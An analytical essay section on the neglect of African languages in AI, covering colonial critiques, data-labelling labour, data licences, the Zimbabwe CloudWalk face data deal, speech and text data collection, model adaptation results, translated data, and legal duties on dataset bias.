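In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) argues that foreign firms bring in tools built around Western priorities, leaving African countries dependent on them and holding back local products. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it would map the population density of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about Africans.

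Birhane's economic evidence is less convincing. She cites a claim that Nigeria imports 90% of its software, but a country with a small software industry would import a lot anyway. She also notes that Britain's Vodafone owned 40% of the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom, which made a profit of $620 million in 2019. The Kenyan government owned 35%, though, and Vodafone's stake shows where some of the profits from digital finance went, but not that borrowers were worse off. Birhane doesn't reject AI as such, and she praises a Kenyan-led project that uses it to detect disease in cassava plants.

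Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, use "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They apply the term to practices such as testing risky technology in countries with weak legal protection. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election. They say the company chose these countries partly for their weaker data laws and planned to use the tools later in Britain and the United States. The dates only partly support the claim about later use, because Kenya's election came after the 2016 US election.

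They also admit that dividing the world into powerful centres and powerless edges can oversimplify people's lives. Their version of the colonial argument is probably the most useful, because readers can check each case and reject the comparison where it doesn't fit.

### Market size and cheap AI

A simpler explanation for the neglect of African languages is that companies invest where they expect to profit. Suppose it costs $5 million to improve a chatbot in one language. The company would recover that within a year from 2.5 million users if each spent an extra $2, but it would need 50 million users if each could afford only an extra ten cents.

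This explanation is largely compatible with the four steps, because it describes how revenue could guide data collection. But it leads to the more hopeful prediction that companies will serve more languages as the cost of adding them falls. The recent progress of the strongest chatbots in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba fits that prediction. However, market size doesn't answer the complaints about who should own the data or share in the profits.

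Cheap AI may also help poorer people most. Someone who lives hours from a doctor or bank could gain more from a mediocre chatbot than someone in London would from an excellent one. Pelonomi Moiloa, who runs the Johannesburg company Lelapa AI, told the South African magazine Acumen that phones are the fastest way for many South Africans to reach services, provided the technology works in their language.

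She also said that big technology companies subsidise up to 90% of the cost of serving their customers, so today's prices may not last. Her company sells rival language tools, which gives her a reason to stress this risk. Even so, poor users can benefit from cheap foreign AI and still become dependent on it, which would leave them in a weak position if prices rose after local competitors had closed.

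### Who labels the data, and whose rules they follow

AI companies often hire labellers through outsourcing firms in poorer countries. Mohamed, Png and Isaac write that this work brings income and flexibility, but often at very low pay and with little attention to safety or support. They suggest that colonial history helps explain where companies find cheap labour and weak enforcement of labour law.

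The best-known disputes over data labelling are in Kenya. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers for the outsourcing firm Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI. The passages included descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for harmful text. OpenAI paid Sama a contract rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs.

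The pay was close to the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time, so it was not unusually low by local standards. But the labellers, unlike receptionists, spent their days reading about torture.

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over working conditions, and more than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 over losing their jobs. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta in Kenya, even though Sama had employed them. That December, *The Guardian* reported that a Kenyan doctor had diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. People who join a lawsuit may be more badly affected than their colleagues, so these diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common the condition is among all moderators.

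The workers rarely write the rules they apply. Meta writes Facebook's content standards, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hiring Kenyans to label data therefore doesn't necessarily bring Kenyan judgement into a model. A labeller who thinks the rules lead to the wrong label for a Swahili insult may have to apply that label anyway or lose marks for accuracy.

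Labelling rules can cause errors even in work that seems purely technical. Ajao describes datasets for teaching software to find names in Igbo text. In Igbo, the name of the Nnamdi Azikiwe Library puts the ordinary words for a library before the man's name. Rules designed for English often leave out those words, so the software marks only "Nnamdi Azikiwe" and may label the building as a person.

Ajao reports that labellers became more consistent, and software found more of the names, when the rules treated the whole phrase as one name. Ajao takes this result from earlier research and gives no figures. If the result is right, labelling more Igbo text under the old rules would only have repeated the mistake.

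### How open data can favour large companies

Researchers who collect African language data often publish it under an open licence, which lets anyone use it on the same terms. Some licences require users to credit the creators, while others, such as Creative Commons Zero (CC0), set no conditions.

*Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) argues that licensing data to everyone on the same terms produces unequal results. A large company has the computers, engineers and customers to turn a dataset into a product quickly. A start-up in Lagos with the same permission may still be applying for grants when the company's product comes out.

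Okorie and Omino illustrate this with a story about four African researchers who build a dataset in 20 languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, and a large technology company uses it to make a translation tool that local schools can't afford. The story is based on conversations with African developers, but it isn't a documented case.

Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, so the researchers in the story still have their data and can build a cheaper tool. But they have lost bargaining power, because after a CC0 release they can't demand a discount for schools or a share of the profits. A licence that kept that power might also have put the company off, leaving speakers with no translation tool.

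In *Open but Incompatible*, van Gassen (2026) checked more than twenty groups of African language datasets and found that some open licences forbid combining them. One common licence requires anyone who adapts a dataset to allow commercial use of the result, while another prohibits it, so nobody can legally publish a mixture of the two. Some datasets also carry misleading licence labels. Tanzil, for example, appears to allow free use with credit but has a clause against altered versions, which rules out splitting the text into tokens or annotating it.

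A legal review confirmed that the widely used JW300 collection broke its source's terms of service, and the OPUS archive removed it. Researchers who had built on JW300 lost a source of translations into African languages because its makers hadn't secured permission.

### Two licences that treat users differently

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which Okorie and Omino developed with other researchers, sets different terms for different users. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre that helped create the licence, lists the main terms. People in developing countries can use, change and share the data there for free, but must share any altered version under the same or a similar licence. Everyone else must first pay a royalty or provide some other benefit, which Okorie and Omino say could be access to computers or an equal part in a joint project.

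Users who break the licence's terms lose their rights automatically but regain them if they correct the violation within 30 days. If a country stops counting as a developing one, its users have five years to adjust. The licence also comes with a form on which contributors agree in advance how to divide the credit.

One term could hurt the businesses that the licence is meant to help. It allows users in developing countries to sell products based on the data, but only outside those countries. This stops a company from charging Kenyans for a tool built from their own speech. It also stops a Kenyan start-up from selling such a tool in Kenya, where it probably understands the customers best.

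The Esethu framework, created by Rajab and colleagues at Lelapa AI and other organisations, avoids this problem. Anyone can use its data for research. Companies need a separate commercial agreement, but African ones pay no fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere and Africans hold the largest share. All fees must go towards producing more language data.

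| User | CC0 | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| University in Kenya | Free | Free | Free |
| University in Germany | Free | Must pay or provide a benefit | Free |
| Kenyan company | Free | Free, but can't sell in developing countries | Free, with a commercial agreement |
| American company | Free | Must pay or provide a benefit | Must pay a fee |

Neither licence has yet been shown to bring in much money. CIPIT's *NOODL* reports that in 2025 Maseno University in Kenya became the first institution to use the Nwulite Obodo licence, for data in Dholuo, the language of the Luo. It will be harder to get a foreign company to pay.

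Rajab and colleagues have released ten hours of Xhosa recordings from eight speakers. They project that reinvested fees could expand this to 893 hours in a year, but their assumptions don't seem to support that figure. They assume monthly revenue starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Over a year, this adds up to about 16% of that cost, enough to pay for less than two more hours at the same price. Reaching 893 hours would require far more customers or much cheaper recording.

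Enforcement is another weakness. Okorie and Omino admit that people who publish a dataset may be unable to trace those who misuse it, and they want governments to set standards for AI developers. In countries where the law lets developers train on published material without permission, a licence may not bind them. Large companies may also support such licences without using data under them. Meta and the Mozilla Foundation, for instance, helped fund the work behind Nwulite Obodo.

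Custom licences could also add to the incompatibility that van Gassen describes. Esethu's research licence and Nwulite Obodo both require altered versions of a dataset to keep the same licence terms, so a researcher who wanted to publish a combined Xhosa and Dholuo dataset would probably need special permission from both owners. This is a problem for small languages, whose researchers often need to pool data.

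### When being included does harm

Payment and credit don't help people who would be safer outside a dataset. The usual example is the Zimbabwean government's framework agreement with CloudWalk, a Chinese face recognition company, which CloudWalk announced in April 2018 (RADII, *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe*). Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* reports that the plan covered financial services and security at airports and stations, and that CloudWalk would help set up a national face database.

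Zimbabwe's government told the public little about the agreements from that visit. MISA Zimbabwe (2018), which campaigns for media freedom, called the details "sketchy" and relied on a Chinese newspaper for information about this one.

Later reports say that CloudWalk supplies technology in exchange for access to Zimbabweans' facial data. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) says that the deal lets the company train its software on citizens' data, which could make the software better at recognising dark-skinned people. The data include the faces of registered voters, who provided them in order to vote.

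It is less clear that CloudWalk ever received them. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reports that in May 2018 the company was training on data it had collected itself while it waited for the government's database. Four years later, Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* announced the transfer in its headline, but the article says only that the company was "getting nearer" to a database of all voters. Another Global Voices article describes a project still proceeding in stages. These reports establish an agreement and a plan to share faces, but not a completed transfer, so people who cite the case as proof that China took Zimbabwe's faces are going beyond the evidence.

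The voter roll might also have been less valuable for training than the reports suggest. Face recognition software learns mainly by comparing several pictures of the same person, and a voter roll may hold only one picture of each voter. The roll would be much more useful for identifying people, because it links faces to names.

Even as a plan, the agreement shows how including people in training data can harm them. Software trained on more Zimbabwean faces should make fewer false matches, but it would also help the government identify people at a protest.

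Exclusion can be just as harmful when people need a system to recognise them. Birhane warns that Kenya's biometric identity scheme required documents that some ethnic and religious minorities have long struggled to get. Without the new ID, they could have trouble getting a job, registering a business or travelling. The remedy for them is easier enrolment, while Zimbabwean voters need other measures, such as a law against reusing their photographs and a way to vote without providing facial images.

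## What better data can repair, and what it cannot

Zimbabwe's voters may be safer outside a dataset, but for most speakers of African languages the problem is too little usable data in their languages. Developers can respond in several ways, from finding existing pages to changing how they train a model. These repairs differ enormously in cost and in the strength of the evidence that they work.

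### Finding pages that already exist

The easiest repair is to give web crawlers the addresses of African-language pages. In the 2025 campaign for Common Crawl, 85 contributors in 19 countries supplied 700 web addresses in 34 languages. Data Science for Social Impact, which ran the campaign, reports that the next crawl reached 38 times as many African domains and added 343,000 pages in African languages, about 490 for each address supplied. Pages in Setswana, a language of Botswana and South Africa, rose by 279%, and pages in Luganda by 160%.

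These figures compare two consecutive crawls, and Common Crawl's coverage changes from crawl to crawl anyway, so the campaign may not explain all of the growth. Only 109,062 pages from the enlarged crawl passed the laboratory's strict language check, so a developer probably couldn't use all 343,000 as they stand. The accepted pages make up about 1% of the 10.2 million documents in the collection the laboratory added them to.

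This is still a very good result for a few weeks of volunteers' work. But the same approach can't help a language whose speakers publish almost nothing online.

### Recording new speech

When a language is mostly spoken rather than written, someone has to create the data. *African Next Voices*, a project run by African universities and other organisations, recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation gave the project a $2.2 million grant, which works out at about $244 per hour of speech. The true cost was probably higher, since Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), who led the work, report that Meta also contributed money.

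Google's WAXAL dataset, released in February 2026 after three years of work, covers 21 languages. Participants described pictures in their own language, which produces more natural speech than reading aloud. Brittle Paper's *Speech Data for 21 African Languages Is Now Open Access* (2026) puts the total at over 11,000 hours, but only about 1,250 of those have transcripts, an average of 60 hours per language. Developers can use untranscribed audio to teach a model the sounds of a language, but they need transcripts to teach it to write down what people say. According to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, the African partners keep ownership of the data they collected, and anyone can use it under an open licence.

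Other programmes have so far announced mainly targets:

| Programme | Delivered | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices | 9,000 hours recorded in 18 languages | |
| WAXAL | Over 11,000 hours recorded in 21 languages, about 1,250 of them transcribed | More languages in later releases |
| Masakhane African Languages Hub | | 500 hours in each of 50 languages |
| Gates Foundation coalition | | AI tools in their own language for 3.4 billion people within five years |

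Masakhane is a pan-African research community founded in 2019. *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* (Chair, 2026) gives the Masakhane Hub's target as 25,000 hours, which would cost about $6 million at $244 an hour.

The Gates Foundation announced its coalition on 21 September 2026, with 60 partners that include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. The joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, commits the partners to open data, shared tests and working tools, but does not specify how many hours or words of data. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that the partners were still deciding how to govern the coalition, and that a secretariat will track each partner's commitments. Until the secretariat publishes those commitments, outsiders can't judge whether the goal is realistic.

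Google is also funding an effort to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech in India, about seven times as much as African Next Voices and WAXAL have recorded together.

### What an hour of speech buys

CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* brings together experiments in which researchers trained speech recognisers on different amounts of audio. Its rough estimate is that each doubling of the training data cuts the word error rate by 19.2%. As a formula,

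word error rate ≈ c × H^(−0.31)

where H is the number of hours and c is a constant. Ten times as much audio would therefore halve the errors. The individual results were:

| Language | Model | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper large-v3 | 100 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper large-v3 | 200 | 9.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | W2v-BERT | 250 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | W2v-BERT | 500 | 9.6% |
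| Swahili | W2v-BERT | 200 | 9.7% |
| Swahili | W2v-BERT | 400 | 8.8% |
| Zulu | W2v-BERT | 250 | 16.3% |
| Kikuyu | W2v-BERT | about 140 | 25.2% |
| Fulani | W2v-BERT | 120 | 57% |

Once the error rate is near 10%, doubling the training data removes only 10–12% of the remaining errors, compared with an average of 19.2%. The Masakhane Hub chose 500 hours because that amount brings the error rate close to 10%, but Whisper came within about a percentage point of 10% with 100 hours of Kinyarwanda. If other languages behaved the same way, the money for 500 hours in one language might do more good if it paid for 100 hours in each of five.

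However, the Kinyarwanda recordings were mostly clear, with one speaker and little background noise. Speech from a market or a bad phone line would probably need more data, so 500 hours may be a sensible margin.

Kikuyu and Fulani did much worse than their hours of recordings would predict. The Kikuyu data included audio with no transcript, letters such as ũ stored in two different ways, and unexplained tags in the text. Extra hours of Kikuyu brought little or no improvement. Fixing 140 hours of bad transcripts could well be a better use of money than recording another 140.

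CLEAR Global concludes that current investment is unlikely to be enough for most of Africa's languages. At the same rate of $244 per hour, 500 hours in each of 2,000 languages would cost about $244 million. Large companies could afford that, but many small languages have no agreed spelling and few people who could transcribe them.

### Showing a small language more often

A developer can also make more of existing text by sampling small languages more often during training. The usual rule is

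p_i ∝ n_i^α

where n_i is the amount of text in language i and p_i is its share of training. With α = 1, each language gets its natural share. With α = 0, all languages get equal shares.

Suppose a dataset has 99 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Yoruba, and the training budget is 100 billion. With α = 0.3, the ratio of 99 to 1 becomes 99^0.3, or about 4 to 1. Yoruba's share rises from 1% to 20%. Training then repeats each Yoruba passage about 20 times and leaves out a fifth of the English.

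Rereading requires no new data, but it can lead to overfitting, in which a model gets better at the passages it was trained on and worse at new text in the same language. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) studied this in *UniMax* using mC4, where English had over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. With α = 0.3 and a budget of a trillion tokens, training would go through the text in the smallest languages over 100 times. In shorter training runs, their smallest model showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba, the middle one a little, and the largest a lot. A setting that works in a trial with a small model can therefore fail in the full-sized one.

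Models also learn languages at different speeds. In translation experiments in *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024), a model began to overfit Romanian, which had less training data, before it had finished learning French, so any stopping point would have hurt performance in at least one of the two. The paper proposes sampling the smaller language heavily at first and less later.

Chung and colleagues instead limit how many times each language's data can be repeated. Starting with the smallest language, they check whether an equal share of the budget would exceed the limit. If it would, that language gets only its maximum, and the rest of the budget goes to the others. With three languages of 1, 10 and 1,000 billion tokens, a budget of 100 billion and a limit of four repeats, the first gets 4 billion, the second 40 billion and the third the remaining 56 billion. This method did better than the usual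 rule on a question-answering test at every model size.

Repeating the same text up to about four times in training seems safe. Princeton's *Lugha-Llama*, an adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.1 to 19 languages, used this limit because earlier research had found no noticeable harm. But even with four repetitions, the 173 smallest languages in the Pretoria laboratory's collection would each get under 4 million tokens, which is still very little.

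### Do languages crowd each other out?

Developers have sometimes limited the number of languages because they feared that each new one would make the model worse at the rest. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on 25 to 400 languages while keeping English at 40 billion tokens. When the other languages kept their natural shares, the model's error in predicting English text was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When small languages got extra weight, the error rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. The researchers attribute this rise to the noisy text that makes up much of the smallest collections.

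The first result is less encouraging than it sounds. When each language keeps its natural share of the training data, the 400th language has too little text to affect the model's English much, but also too little for the model to learn much of that language.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, looked at the harder case, in which every language gets an equal share. They fitted this formula to their experiments:

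error = E + A × K^0.11 / N^a + B × K^(−0.04) / D^b

K is the number of languages, N the size of the model and D the amount of text per language. E, A, B, a and b are constants. The 0.11 means that each added language leaves less of the model's capacity for the others, and the −0.04 means that training on one language also slightly improves the model's performance in others. To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large, 2.74 times as much text in total and about 3.8 times as much computation.

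So a large company can afford to offset crowding, though the problem is real. But the formula applies only if the text exists. Quadrupling the number of languages reduces the text needed in each one by 32%, which helps little if the new languages have less than 1% as much text as the old ones.

### Adapting a model that already exists

Few African institutions could pay to train a large model from scratch, and they may not need to. Longpre and colleagues found that further training an existing multilingual model works better when the training uses fewer than about 144 billion tokens. Training from scratch becomes the better option somewhere between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Kiswahili, one of the African languages with the most data, has about 3.5 billion tokens in the Pretoria collection.

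Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, adapted five open models to 20 African languages with about 25 billion tokens of text. These are average scores on the seven tasks of the shorter AfroBench test, with English for comparison:

| Model | African languages, before | African languages, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.9 | 49.6 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
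| Gemma 3 4B | 39.5 | 48.2 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.2 | 59.1 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.2 | 59.3 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 39.9 | 63.8 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

These are large gains for the money. Adapting the largest model would take very roughly 1,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or a few thousand dollars in rent, judging by its size and the efficiency that Yu and colleagues report. This estimate excludes failed experiments, salaries and the cost of collecting the text.

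The Qwen models improved most, although the smaller one had the lowest starting score in African languages. On general-knowledge questions, the larger one rose from 39.7 to 52.2, while Gemma 3 12B, which already handled the languages fairly well, rose only from 48.8 to 49.5. A likely explanation is that Qwen could already answer many of these questions in English, so adaptation only had to improve its African languages.

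The benefit is mostly limited to the languages in the training text. On three African languages that Yu and colleagues left out, score changes ranged from −4.8 to +4.4 points. Most of the models also got worse at English, even though they included English in the training text to prevent this.

### Adapted models against frontier models

The best adapted model scored 63.8, not far below the 67.0 that the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* gives for GPT-4.1. But Yu and colleagues covered more languages and scored translation differently, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4.1 is also well behind today's best models.

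Frontier models have scored much higher than adapted models when researchers have asked both the same questions. In NaijaFacts, the adapted N-ATLaS scored 6% on Nigerian facts in Igbo, while GPT-5.6 scored 31%.

A larger open model with no adaptation can compete with adapted models. Gemma 3 27B averaged 60.3 in the AfriqueLLM tests and beat the best adapted model on four of the seven tasks, including general knowledge. The adapted model scored higher overall mainly because it was much better at translation and mathematics.

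Models that African teams train from scratch are smaller still. Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) built MzansiLM for South Africa's 11 written official languages. After training for the task, it scored 78.5% at sorting Xhosa news by topic, but when given only a few examples of a reasoning task, it did little better than guessing. allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026) describes MORENA, which covers 12 African languages and has 1.5 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the best AfriqueLLM model.

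A small model can still be the right choice for a clinic that wants to sort patients' messages on its own computer without sending them abroad, but it is poorly suited to answering open-ended questions about medicine.

### Translated and synthetic text

If people haven't written enough in a language to train a model, software can translate text into it. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate English web pages and mathematics problems with worked solutions into 17 African languages. They conclude that this text, along with computer code and mathematics, improved their models.

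In their own comparison, most of the gain came from the code and mathematics. The smallest model scored 10.7 on mathematics questions in African languages when trained on African text alone. Adding code and mathematics raised the score to 14.7, and adding the translations raised it to 14.8. Translation quality went up by about a point, and general knowledge fell slightly. The translated text was only about 1% of the total, so a larger amount might do more.

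Data quality seems to matter more for bigger models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 30.9 in mathematics when trained on GPT-4.1's translations, compared with 27.8 when trained on a somewhat larger but noisier set of ready-made translation pairs.

Synthetic speech has helped less. CLEAR Global reports improvements of around 6% in Dholuo and Chichewa, but the speech recognisers were still too inaccurate for practical use. For Kanuri, a language of north-eastern Nigeria and its neighbours, some models prompted to write sentences for the synthetic voices wrote them in Hausa. A model needs enough training data in a language to produce good examples of it, so the method works worst for the languages that most lack data.

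Translated text also carries the outlook of the original. A Hausa version of an American article about school lunches teaches a model Hausa words, but it also teaches the model to treat American school lunches as the norm. Yu and colleagues chose topics such as food, politics and history, where this is most likely to matter. They didn't measure the effect, and their tests would probably have missed it. Several of those tests are translated from English, so models trained on translated text may even score unusually well on them.

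Translated text is therefore safest for subjects that change little from place to place, such as arithmetic or how a vaccine works. Even then, someone who speaks the language should check it. The Gates Foundation has warned that when a pregnant Malawian woman says her water has broken, a model could translate her words into English as "thrown away water".

### Datasheets and legal duties

A datasheet documents how a dataset was created, who and what is in it, and what it is suitable for. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind Gender Shades, proposed the idea with colleagues in 2018. A datasheet doesn't add any Kikuyu data, but it could have explained the unclear tags in the Kikuyu transcripts before anyone trained a model on them.

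A datasheet is reliable only if someone has checked the data it describes. mC4's developers could have listed Shona in a datasheet without knowing that most of the text labelled as Shona was in another language. A useful datasheet for a multilingual collection would give the share of correct text in each language, as judged by people who read a sample.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants, to examine their data for bias. Under Article 10, they must also make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. These rules were due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so developers may not have to comply yet.

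Even in full force, Article 10 would do little for most Africans. It requires data that suits the people a developer intends to use the system on, and for a product sold in Europe those are mainly Europeans. A hiring tool could meet the standard in Hamburg and still work badly in Kano. The article also does not cover the general training of a chatbot that nobody has put to a high-risk use.

African data protection laws impose narrower duties. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information complete and accurate. Kenya's 2019 act and Nigeria's 2023 act give people some protection against decisions made entirely by software. None of the three requires a developer to show that a training set represents the people a system will judge. The African Union's 2024 strategy on AI isn't binding. A Kenyan refused a loan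 by software might therefore be able to challenge the decision, but would have trouble challenging the data the software was trained on.

### When balanced data leaves the bias in place

AfriqueLLM's training text had nearly as many tokens in Yoruba (1.03 billion) as in English (1.07 billion). After training on it, the best model averaged 61.2 in Yoruba and 79.9 in English, a gap of about 19 points, down from about 50 before. But the data was not fully balanced, because the model's original training had already included an enormous amount of English, and the Yoruba total counts the same 258 million tokens four times.

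Balancing the groups in a dataset can fail to remove bias. In 2019, Tianlu Wang and colleagues selected photographs so that each activity or object appeared equally often with men and with women. The models they trained on these photographs still exaggerated the links between gender and those activities and objects, about as much as models trained on the unbalanced photographs.

The researchers suggest that the cause is unlabelled details in the pictures. For example, men and women might cook equally often in the pictures, but children might often appear in kitchens and appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection. A model can then use the children as a clue to cooking and label more women than men as cooks.

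A third cause is the choice of label. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

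More records of Black patients would only have made the software better at predicting that less would be spent on their care. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%. A Nigerian hospital that also judged health by past spending would rate people who couldn't afford treatment as healthy, however many of them were in its records.
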